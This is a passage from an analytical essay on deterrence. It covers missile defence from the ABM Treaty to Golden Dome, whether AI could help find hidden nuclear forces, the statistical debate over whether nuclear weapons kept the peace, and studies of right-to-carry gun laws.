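These figures assume that a shield stops the same percentage of any attack, but real shields are easier to overwhelm. Suppose that A can intercept at most 90 missiles. If B fires all 300 of its missiles at A's cities, 210 get through, so the shield gives A little protection against a first strike. But if A strikes first and B replies with its 150 surviving missiles, only 60 get through. B's planners will notice that A's shield would work much better after an American-style "damage-limiting" attack on B's silos than it would if A had not attacked first.

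Donald Brennan and others would still have preferred to defend people. If both sides had perfect shields, neither would need to threaten the other's cities. But they would have to build the shields gradually, and the first state with a 60% effective shield would be in a strong position while its lead lasted. A very good shield on one side could therefore be worse for peace than no shields, even if perfect shields on both sides would be better than either.

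### From the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

By the late 1960s, the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and the United States was planning its own. The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down within months of it becoming operational.

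According to Jervis, one reason for the treaty was to keep either side from protecting its population. Another was that interceptors were expensive and the other side could overwhelm them with extra warheads. The treaty did not limit those warheads, and both superpowers went on fitting several to each missile. This made a first strike against silos more attractive, even as the limits on interceptors made retaliation more certain.

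President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. He argued that the treaty prevented America from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states, and that Russia was no longer an enemy. The resulting system went into service in 2004 and now has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California. Even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026).

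The gloomiest predictions did not come true at first. Russia and the United States had signed a treaty to reduce their deployed warheads only weeks before the withdrawal took effect. In 2018, however, Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. One was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles underwater, where no missile shield could stop it. Putin's claim doesn't prove that the shield caused Russia to build these weapons, since a leader has reason to blame a rival for weapons he wanted anyway. But a weapon that avoids the shield is what the missile example would lead us to expect.

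In January 2025, President Trump ordered a far more ambitious shield, now called Golden Dome, to defend the United States against missile attacks from any adversary, including Russia and China. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that Trump first put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish the system within three years. The administration's estimate has since risen to $185 billion. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that a system matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

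About $720 billion of that would pay for interceptors on 7,800 satellites, which could engage ten long-range missiles launched at almost the same time. That comes to $72 billion per missile, and Russia or China could add an eleventh for a tiny fraction of that price. The CBO found that even the full system could not completely counter a large attack by either country.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the CBO is not estimating what he is building. Outsiders have found this hard to check, because the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO's analysts. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein described a narrower plan in September 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, would defend against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due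 by 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. But MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that Guetlein told lawmakers the interceptors would not go into production unless they were affordable. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that he also warned the effort would probably end without extra funding. In September, the Senate majority leader indicated that the next $18 billion was unlikely to arrive.

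By Jervis's reasoning, the narrower plan is less alarming than the original order. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack helps preserve the ability to retaliate, as defending missile silos does. But interceptors that protect the president also protect Washington, and planners in Beijing have to consider how well the 2035 version could stop whatever weapons China had left after an American first strike. They have no treaty to reassure them, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

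### Could AI find the hidden missiles?

Interceptors are only one way to escape retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined in *Foreign Affairs* (2025) whether AI might provide others. In a November 2025 interview about the article on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three routes. A state could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in what strategists call a "splendid" first strike, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build a shield good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back.

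The worry that technology might make arsenals vulnerable is older than modern AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that states were losing the ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. According to a summary of Lieber's talk at King's College London, more accurate weapons had made hardened silos less protective, and better remote sensing had made weapons harder to hide. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its own counterforce weapons and avoid shrinking its arsenal. That is a natural conclusion for one state, but if its rivals follow the same advice, every state's missiles become less safe.

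*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) raises the concern that a large lead in AI could make possible a disarming strike that starts and ends a great-power war within hours. How plausible this is depends on which weapons the attacker has to find.

**Submarines.** Water blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another, and commercial shipping is making the ocean louder. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, from sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and from satellite radar that might pick up a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could extend the search.

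Winter-Levy thinks this would still be very hard. Watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most of them have little endurance. Defenders can jam sensors, or play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. He cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least the next twenty years.

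From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The Americans never came close to being able to find every submarine at once, but the episode shows that a force can be much easier to find than its owner thinks.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is more promising for finding these, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training image-recognition software. An attacker may not need to know each truck's exact location. In most unclassified models, the attacker narrows down the area and bombards it with nuclear weapons.

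The size of that area depends on how old the sighting is. For example, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 8 kilometres after ten minutes and within 25 kilometres after half an hour. The area to attack grows ninefold, from roughly 220 to 1,960 square kilometres, although a truck that has to stay on roads could be in fewer places. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area, so a defender can offset an attacker's better software by driving faster. Defenders can also hide trucks in tunnels, stretch netting over roads or build decoys. Lalwani pointed to work by Thomas MacDonald on such countermeasures, many of which need no advanced technology.

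### Interception and command

AI might also improve missile defence by predicting a missile's path or telling warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn from data about decoys, and rivals can hide their best ones or deliberately mislead observers during tests. An attacker can also send many decoys for the price of one interceptor. Software can't quickly change that, because the interceptors still have to be built, which would give rivals years to watch and respond. This part of the reassuring case is better supported than most, since decades of work on missile defence have not produced a shield that could stop a large attack.

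The communications that connect leaders, sensors and weapons are harder to assess. By Lalwani's count, American nuclear command alone relies on more than 150 separate systems. AI could help hackers disable some of them, or at least delay a response while other weapons attacked the silos and submarines. Outsiders can't say how likely this is, because governments keep both the weaknesses and the defences secret. Winter-Levy called cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command. That estimate is also the most likely to become outdated, because it depends on how fast AI improves at hacking.

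An attacker would still face several obstacles. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has wiped out the government. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet-era system designed to ensure retaliation if an attack kills the leadership. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, because the enemy might notice the test and mistake it for the start of a war.

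### How certain does an attacker have to be?

A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, twice the threshold of 100 in the missile example, so one survivor could be enough for unacceptable harm. Suppose a country has twelve submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all twelve only 54% of the time. At 99% each, it succeeds 89% of the time, which still leaves a one in nine chance of catastrophe. If it must also destroy sixty mobile launchers, at 99% each, its chance of destroying everything falls to 48%.

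Assuming that each submarine is detected independently favours the defender, because submarines share a design and a breakthrough that reveals one may reveal them all. But a trick that fools the attacker's sensors may also hide them all. An attacker who had never tried the detection method in war would have trouble telling whether it was working or being fooled. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine someone telling the president that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Even a president who believed this would have to risk American cities on the system being right.

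The strongest disagreement is about whether the attacker needs a perfect result. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of an arsenal is nearly pointless, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They disagree about how large *R* is, which better sensors can't settle. If AI let A destroy 290 of B's 300 missiles, the remaining ten would deter A if its threshold were five arriving missiles, but might not if it were prepared to lose twenty cities.

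*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* explains that some optimists go further and hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate a preemptive strike and didn't want another war. That is some evidence of restraint, but those leaders did not fear that a rival's AI might disarm them if they waited.

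### When fear of a breakthrough is enough

Much of the reassurance depends on defenders having time to react. A rival would easily notice a network of millions of underwater sensors, but it could easily miss software that found new patterns in old satellite images, and so might not know that it needed new decoys. If AI went from modest to superhuman abilities within months, there could be a dangerous period before anyone adapted. Perry World House notes that militaries take years to work new technology into their training and routines, which would slow the attacker down as well. But an intelligence agency might be able to adopt better image analysis faster than an army could adopt a new weapon.

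AI can also help the hider. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes fake imagery inserted into satellite feeds and underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. Both sides in Ukraine already use many decoys that mimic the heat and radar signatures of real weapons, so there is wartime evidence that deception can waste an enemy's ammunition, but there is no comparable evidence for nuclear forces. Edward Geist, of the research organisation RAND, thinks some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far.

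Geist has also written that it is "far from obvious" what would happen if deception had the advantage over detection. Governments that can't tell how many of the other side's weapons are real may hesitate to strike, but they may also build more missiles and scout more aggressively as a precaution. Jervis hoped that peaceful states could recognise each other by their weapons. This would be harder, because hiding missiles well enough to deter an attack also means hiding how many there are.

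A state that merely fears a breakthrough may protect its ability to retaliate in ways that make an accidental war more likely. It can drive its launchers faster, send fewer messages that an enemy might intercept, let lower-ranking officers decide to fire, or hand part of the decision to a machine. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons (Horowitz 2026), but Perry World House points out that governments have yet to turn such statements into formal commitments.

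## Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945 but have fought none in the eight decades since, and no country has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another that could fire one back. This is the best-known success claimed for deterrence. Nuclear powers have still fought each other. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea in the early 1950s, when both countries had the bomb, and Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969. Neither fight grew into anything like the world wars.

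### Waltz's case for the bomb

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), subtitled "More May Be Better", the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for keeping the peace. He argued that conventional wars often start because leaders misjudge them, as Europe's did in 1914. In 1941, Japan gambled on a series of possible but not very likely events. Leaders could take such gambles because even defeat would probably be distant and limited.

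A leader facing nuclear weapons is unsure whether the country will survive, and can see the danger without carefully comparing the two arsenals. Waltz thought that when people are asking whether they would lose two cities or ten, they stop thinking about running risks and start worrying about how to avoid them. He contrasted Britain and France, which blundered carelessly into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory, with Kennedy and Khrushchev, who were cautious during the Cuban missile crisis.

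Waltz expected the same caution from new nuclear states, including poor and unstable ones. Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya were usually cited as rulers too irrational to trust with the bomb, but Waltz pointed out that both became cautious when foreign retaliation might have threatened their rule. A small country might need only ten real weapons and ten dummies to deter an attack, because no general could promise to destroy them all. In 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest.

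Waltz did not claim that nobody would ever use nuclear weapons. If weak states used them, he wrote, "the world will not end". That is true, but it would still be a catastrophe for the people living in those states. He also thought it fortunate that the weapons were spreading slowly, because rapid changes can be unsettling.

He credited the peace to two changes after 1945, the arrival of nuclear weapons and the reduction of the great powers to two, which makes it harder to say how much the bomb contributed. With only two great powers, each knew exactly who threatened it, and neither depended much on allies who might desert it. The great powers have stayed at peace since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which suggests that having two of them was not essential, but for much of that time the United States had no serious rival. Perry World House describes today's world as one of three nuclear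 "peers", a situation with little precedent.

### Sagan and the near misses

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued the opposite case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with Waltz. Waltz mostly asked what a sensible government would do with nuclear weapons, while Sagan asked what the organisations that look after them would do. Armed services follow routines that work badly in some situations, protect their own interests and are often reluctant to report mistakes. A military unit may have good reasons to take shortcuts even when its government has every reason to prevent an accident.

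Waltz agreed that a deterrent force must be able to survive an attack without firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and that nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without permission. He thought new nuclear states could meet these requirements. The superpowers had far more money and experience, but still had some trouble with false alarms and control of their weapons.

The American false alarm of 9 November 1979 is the best documented of the three cases here, because the government investigated it and later released many of the documents. Screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and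 radars directly and found no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he didn't expect the Americans to start a war with only five missiles. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of a launch. A retired Soviet general confirmed the alarm in the 1990s, so there is little doubt that it happened, but what we know of Petrov's reasoning comes mainly from Petrov himself. It is unclear how close the Soviet Union came to firing. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors could have waited to see whether ground radars confirmed the attack.

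The evidence is weakest for the most frightening story, that of the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. American naval records confirm the chase, but accounts of what happened inside the submarine depend on memories that became public decades later. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said that the captain, exhausted and out of touch with Moscow, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and that a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him down. The commander of another Soviet submarine doubted this account. Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights.

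Somebody caught the error every time, which supports the optimists' case best in 1979, when the staff followed a checking procedure that worked. The 1983 and 1962 incidents support it less, because the outcome may have depended on who was on duty or on board. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate a completely unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz has to be right every time.

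### How much can eighty years prove?

Waltz has been right so far, but a fairly dangerous world could also have gone about eighty years without a nuclear war. The table shows how likely that is at three levels of risk, if the risk is the same every year. The last column assumes that someone first considers the three levels equally likely and then learns that there was no war.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | How likely this level of risk is, given 80 years without one |
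|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 63% |
| 1% | 45% | 31% |
| 3% | 9% | 6% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war are some evidence of safety. They make a yearly risk of 3% look unlikely, and they lower this person's average estimate from about 1.4% a year to about 0.6%. But they are only weak evidence on whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%, and the difference matters a great deal, because at 1% a year the chance of a nuclear war within the next century is 63%. Even after taking the eighty safe years into account, this person should expect a 27% chance of a nuclear war in the next eighty.

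The real risk has surely varied, and was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in 1995. This makes it even harder to use the past as a guide, since a long quiet period may be little help in predicting how the next crisis will go.

### Comparing the long peace with earlier history

Another approach is to ask whether the years since the Second World War were unusual compared with the century before it. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He called the deadliest quarter of them "large", which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, only five began, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset's later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), describes the method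 in more detail.

Clauset then simulated many histories in which nothing changed after the Second World War. Each kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but drew the size of every war at random from the full list. The chance of a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940 was about 62%. War sizes vary so much that long runs of small wars are normal. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could confidently tell it from luck by this method. Even if no large war had started after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

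The peace may still have been more than luck. The rate of large wars halved, but Clauset's method would need at least another century to confirm that the change was real. He ruled out only a dramatic change in the underlying risk. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that a model that included where the wars were fought, by whom and why might need less time.

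His figures also cover wars between all states, but the claim for deterrence is mainly about states with nuclear weapons. The war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s was one of the deadliest since 1945, but neither country had nuclear weapons, so the war isn't evidence against Waltz. A better test would compare pairs of states that both have nuclear weapons with pairs that don't.

### Do nuclear pairs fight less?

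Robert Rauchhaus (2009) made this comparison in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, using records of military disputes between every pair of states. When only one state had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were both more likely. When both had them, the odds of war dropped steeply, although they seemed to take more risks in smaller disputes. Except for that added risk-taking, this was roughly what Waltz would have hoped for.

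*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, notes that earlier work had estimated that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Bell and Miller had rerun the 2009 analysis with its author's data and code, and they explained in a 2013 blog post that a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million. Using what they considered better methods, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without nuclear weapons. Nuclear pairs were also not significantly more likely to have small clashes, once the analysis accounted for how much they had fought before both had nuclear weapons.

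There is too little history for any method to support a figure like 2.7 million. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts only 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, which existed for a combined 1,115 years. If each pair had a one in 370 chance of going to war each year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no wars. So even a record with no wars could not show that the yearly risk was much lower than one in 370, let alone millions of times lower than for other pairs.

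The same shortage of data limits Bell and Miller's result, so their failure to find a significant difference is only weak evidence that there is none. They allowed that nuclear weapons might still deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. They argued more convincingly that the peace could have other causes, since most nuclear states are far apart and even a conventional war between great powers would be terribly destructive.

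It is also hard to know which countries to compare nuclear pairs with. On Bailo and Goldsmith's 0-to-6 scale of conflict, nuclear pairs average 0.25 and pairs without any nuclear weapons average 0.01. This difference is weak evidence that the bomb causes war, because countries with dangerous enemies are more likely to want one, while most of the nearly 14,000 non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. Rauchhaus's analysis gave Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict at all, but several of these were allies such as Britain and France, which would probably have stayed at peace without the bomb.

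Bell and Miller did find that a nuclear state has more small clashes with non-nuclear opponents. They thought this was most likely because nuclear states take on wider interests, which bring them into dispute with countries they had never fought before. A later reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, found that results of this kind were less robust than claimed, but it did find robust evidence that other states are less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear-armed state. That fits the idea that the bomb protects its holder, a more modest claim than that it keeps the peace between pairs of rivals.

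### Safe enough for smaller wars?

If two countries are confident that a small war won't turn into a nuclear one, they may be more willing to fight it. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) describes this as the *stability-instability paradox*, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder had proposed in the 1960s with the superpowers in mind. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model, in which conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, the secure second-strike forces that deter nuclear war also remove a reason to avoid smaller wars.

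The usual example is the Kargil War of 1999. The year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions on the Indian side. India drove them back peak by peak, in fighting that killed more than a thousand people. India had crossed into Pakistan in its wars of 1965 and 1971, but this time its cabinet ordered ground and air forces not to cross the line. According to *Conditional restraint*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the government kept to this limit even when the first weeks went badly.

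Scholars disagree about why India held back. General V. P. Malik, who led the Indian army at the time, said the politicians wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly, a specialist on South Asia, replied that the Indian public was angry and an election was coming, so world opinion could hardly have restrained the government without the fear of Pakistan's bomb. Gerchicoff also thinks nuclear deterrence best explains why the war stayed small, while the Bulletin article argues that Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence at all. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt the evidence can settle this. The two explanations may be connected, since foreign governments had more reason to press for restraint when both countries had nuclear weapons.

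There is a similar dispute about whether the bomb made Pakistan bolder. An article in War on the Rocks, *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, says it did not.

Snyder's version of the paradox also does not fit Kargil well. India had stronger conventional forces, so if nobody had feared a nuclear war, it could have answered the incursion with a large invasion, and Pakistan would have had good reason not to attack. In a model by the political scientist Robert Powell, which Bailo and Goldsmith use, a real danger of escalation protects the weaker side. India holds back its full strength because using it might make Pakistan desperate enough to escalate, and this gives Pakistan room for a limited attack.

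On Snyder's view, a government could discourage small wars by making nuclear escalation more likely, but on Powell's, this might encourage a weaker rival to launch small attacks.

Bailo and Goldsmith tested whether nuclear rivals fight more by comparing three pairs of countries with artificial twins, each a blend of non-nuclear pairs with a similar history. The twin for India and Pakistan was mostly a mixture of Egypt-Israel and Greece-Turkey. Its level of conflict followed the real one reasonably well until 1990, when they date Pakistan's bomb. After that, the real level jumped and the twin's hardly changed. There was no such jump for China and India after 1988 or for North Korea and the United States after 2006, although the data for the latter pair ran for only four more years.

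So the paradox fits one case out of three, the one that first made people take the theory seriously. Even there, the measure can mislead, because it gives every war with at least a thousand deaths the same score for deaths, so Kargil counts as heavily as the much bloodier war of 1971. India and Pakistan may have been fighting more often but on a smaller scale, which an optimist about deterrence would count as a partial success.

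The fighting of May 2025 makes the smaller scale less reassuring. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. According to Perry World House, the conflict grew within days of the first Indian strikes to include airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* counts it as the latest of several crises since Kargil, and holds that deterrence "undoubtedly" helped to prevent a full-scale war. That is plausible, but "undoubtedly" is too strong because nobody can observe the same crises without nuclear weapons. India also no longer kept to the limit it had set in 1999. If the two governments conclude from each crisis that they can safely go a little further in the next, they may not learn where the real limit is until they have crossed it.

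### Applying the record to another technology

The nuclear record gives reasonable support to the narrow claim that leaders take great care not to start a full-scale war when they are sure it would destroy their own country. Whether this applies to another technology depends on whether leaders would be as sure. They were sure about nuclear weapons because everyone had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima and because, as Waltz noted, a country could lose at least one city for every warhead its enemy could deliver. If a weapon had never been used, or the enemy might quietly disable it, leaders would be guessing about the outcome of a war, much as they were in 1914.

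The superpowers also had time to learn. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years, and when warning systems gave false alarms, people usually had at least a few minutes to check them. There is no comparable record for a technology that spreads to thousands of groups within a year, or that acts before anyone can check an alarm.

The record is an even weaker reason to deliberately create a second balance of terror, because both would have to hold. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1%, which the past eighty years don't rule out, the chance of avoiding one for the next eighty is 45%. If a second balance carried the same risk, independent of the first, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes would fall to 20%.

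## Does arming citizens make a society safer?

Tens of millions of Americans own guns, and the police have counted murders and robberies for decades. That makes guns the best place to look for evidence that a society is safer when destructive power is widely spread. The best-known slogan for this idea comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Beyond This Horizon* (1942), in which a character remarks that an armed society is a polite society. Men in the novel carry guns and fight duels over bad manners. A man who doesn't want to fight can go unarmed, but he has to wear an armband and give way to armed men, who are treated more politely than he is.

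Later writers gave better arguments for arming citizens than that it makes people polite. The economist John Lott argued in *More Guns, Less Crime* (1998) that criminals avoid victims who may shoot back, and that this also protects unarmed people if criminals can't tell who has a gun. Others hold that an armed public is hard for a government to oppress. These arguments need separate evidence, because guns could deter criminals without deterring oppressive governments, or the reverse.

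### How a hidden gun might protect the unarmed

There is some direct evidence that criminals fear armed victims. *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (Lott and Mustard, 1996) cites a survey of prisoners in ten American states, 56% of whom said that criminals would not attack someone they knew to be armed. The paper also notes that residents were at home during almost half of burglaries in Canada and Britain, but only 13% of those in the United States. The burglary figures are weaker evidence than the survey because the countries differ in many other ways.

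A robber who sees that someone has a gun can rob someone else instead, but he can't do this when guns are hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that he expects to gain $100 from each robbery and that being shot at is as bad for him as losing $2,000.

| | Chance that the victim shoots | Expected cost to the robber | Does robbery pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody carries a gun | 0% | $0 | Yes |
| 6% of people carry openly | 0%, if he picks an unarmed victim | $0 | Yes, against the other 94% |
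| 6% carry hidden guns | 6% | $120 | No |
| 6% carry hidden guns, but the robber draws his own gun first | 2% | $40 | Yes |

Lott argues that when guns are concealed, the six people in a hundred who carry them protect everyone, because criminals cannot tell who is armed. This is the most attractive part of his argument, since the people who carry guns make their unarmed neighbours safer instead of alarming them. In deterrence between states, by contrast, each government usually wants its enemy to know exactly who can retaliate.

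The last row shows how the protection can fail. A robber who worries about hidden guns may bring his own and use it sooner. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's terms, the victim's gun weakens the robber's predatory motive but strengthens his preemptive one.

A deterred criminal may also go elsewhere. Reason's *Gun Shy* (1998) reports a study in which Lott and Stephen Bronars found that when a county made it easier to carry guns, murder rose by 9.4% and robbery by 7.1% in neighbouring counties that had not. They interpreted this as criminals moving to places with fewer armed victims. If they were right, deterrence was working, but part of its apparent benefit came from crime moving to neighbouring counties.

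Nobody knows how often Americans defend themselves with guns. Estimates from the 1990s range from about 80,000 times a year to 2.5 million. The low figure comes from a government survey that asks about self-defence only after a respondent mentions a crime, so it may miss attacks that a gun prevented. The high figure equals about 1.3% of American adults at the time. If one adult in a hundred exaggerated an incident or misremembered its date, that would add nearly two million to the estimate.

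### Lott and Mustard's county data

Changes in state law let researchers avoid this problem by looking at crime itself. Moody and Marvell explain in *Debate on Shall Issue Laws* that a "may-issue" law gives officials considerable discretion over who may carry a concealed handgun, and that officials usually want evidence of a particular need. Under a "shall-issue" law, they can refuse a permit only to people who have been convicted of crimes or have been mentally ill. States that have shall-issue laws, or require no permit at all, are called right-to-carry states. According to a review for the Manhattan Institute, their number grew from five at the start of the 1980s to 31 by 1996.

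In *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (1997), Lott and Mustard used records from all 3,054 American counties from 1977 to 1992. They compared changes in crime in counties after their states adopted right-to-carry laws with changes elsewhere over the same years, allowing for differences such as arrest rates. By their most conservative estimates, the laws reduced murders by 8%, aggravated assaults by 7%, rapes by 5% and robberies by 3%. They calculated that there would have been about 1,500 fewer murders in 1992 if the remaining states had adopted such laws. They also found that some criminals switched to property crimes in which they were unlikely to meet the victim, as the deterrence argument predicts.

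The comparison is fair only under the *parallel trends* assumption, which is that crime in both groups of counties would have followed the same path without the new laws. The crack trade made this assumption doubtful because in the late 1980s it drove up murder in large cities, many of them in states such as New York and California that had not adopted right-to-carry laws. A method that compares the two groups may then credit the laws for a smaller rise in murder that occurred because the crack epidemic was mostly in other states.

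In 2004, a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the evidence using data up to 2000. The estimated effect of the laws changed a great deal depending on which other variables the calculation included, so the panel declined to say whether the laws raised or lowered crime. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the evidence showed that murders had fallen after states adopted the laws. The other fifteen members replied that "the scientific evidence does not support his position."

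### Building a state that never changed its law

John Donohue, a law professor at Stanford, has been Lott's most persistent critic. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, used data up to 2014 and a newer technique called *synthetic control*. For each state that adopted a right-to-carry law, they built a blend of other states whose combined earlier crime record closely matched that state's. They then used the blend to estimate how much crime the state would have had without the law.

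Suppose a state has 500 violent crimes per 100,000 people when it adopts the law, and a weighted average of two other states, 60% of one and 40% of the other, has the same rate and a similar history. Ten years later, the two states' rates are 380 and 430, so their weighted average is 400. If the adopting state's rate is 456, its crime has fallen since the law passed but is 14% higher than we would expect from the average.

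Donohue and his co-authors found an effect of about that size. Across 33 states that adopted the laws between 1981 and 2007, violent crime was 13 to 15% higher after ten years than in the blends. The median state was about 12% higher, so a few extreme states did not produce the result on their own. The researchers also tested states without a new law as if they had adopted one, and the results made chance an unlikely explanation for the main finding. The estimates for murder and property crime were also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

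A cruder comparison would have made right-to-carry laws look much worse. Donohue and colleagues report that between 1977 and 2014, violent crime fell by 42.3% in states that never adopted these laws and by only 4.3% in states that did. Controlling only for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year reduced that 38-point gap to about 20 points.

Lott has replied that the date of a law is a poor measure of how many people carry guns. States that changed their laws later often charged higher fees and required more training, so fewer people got permits. This is a good objection to treating all the laws alike, but it doesn't explain why violent crime would rise. He also argues that permit holders are unusually law-abiding. Florida issued 221,443 licences between 1987 and 1994, and he and Mustard counted only 18 crimes involving firearms by licence holders.

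But a law can increase crime even if permit holders commit very little of it. Thieves steal guns from cars and handbags, and the police spend time on armed disputes that they could have spent on other cases. A later study of 47 large cities, by Donohue and three other researchers, tried to measure these effects. *Study finds right to carry laws lead to higher gun crime*, a summary from the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA), reports that after cities came under shall-issue laws, violent crime with guns rose by 29% and gun theft by 35%, while the rate at which police solved violent crimes fell by 13%. The researchers attributed roughly two-thirds of the increase in violent crime to gun theft and weaker policing. The figure for policing is hard to interpret, because police who have more crimes to solve may solve a smaller share of them.

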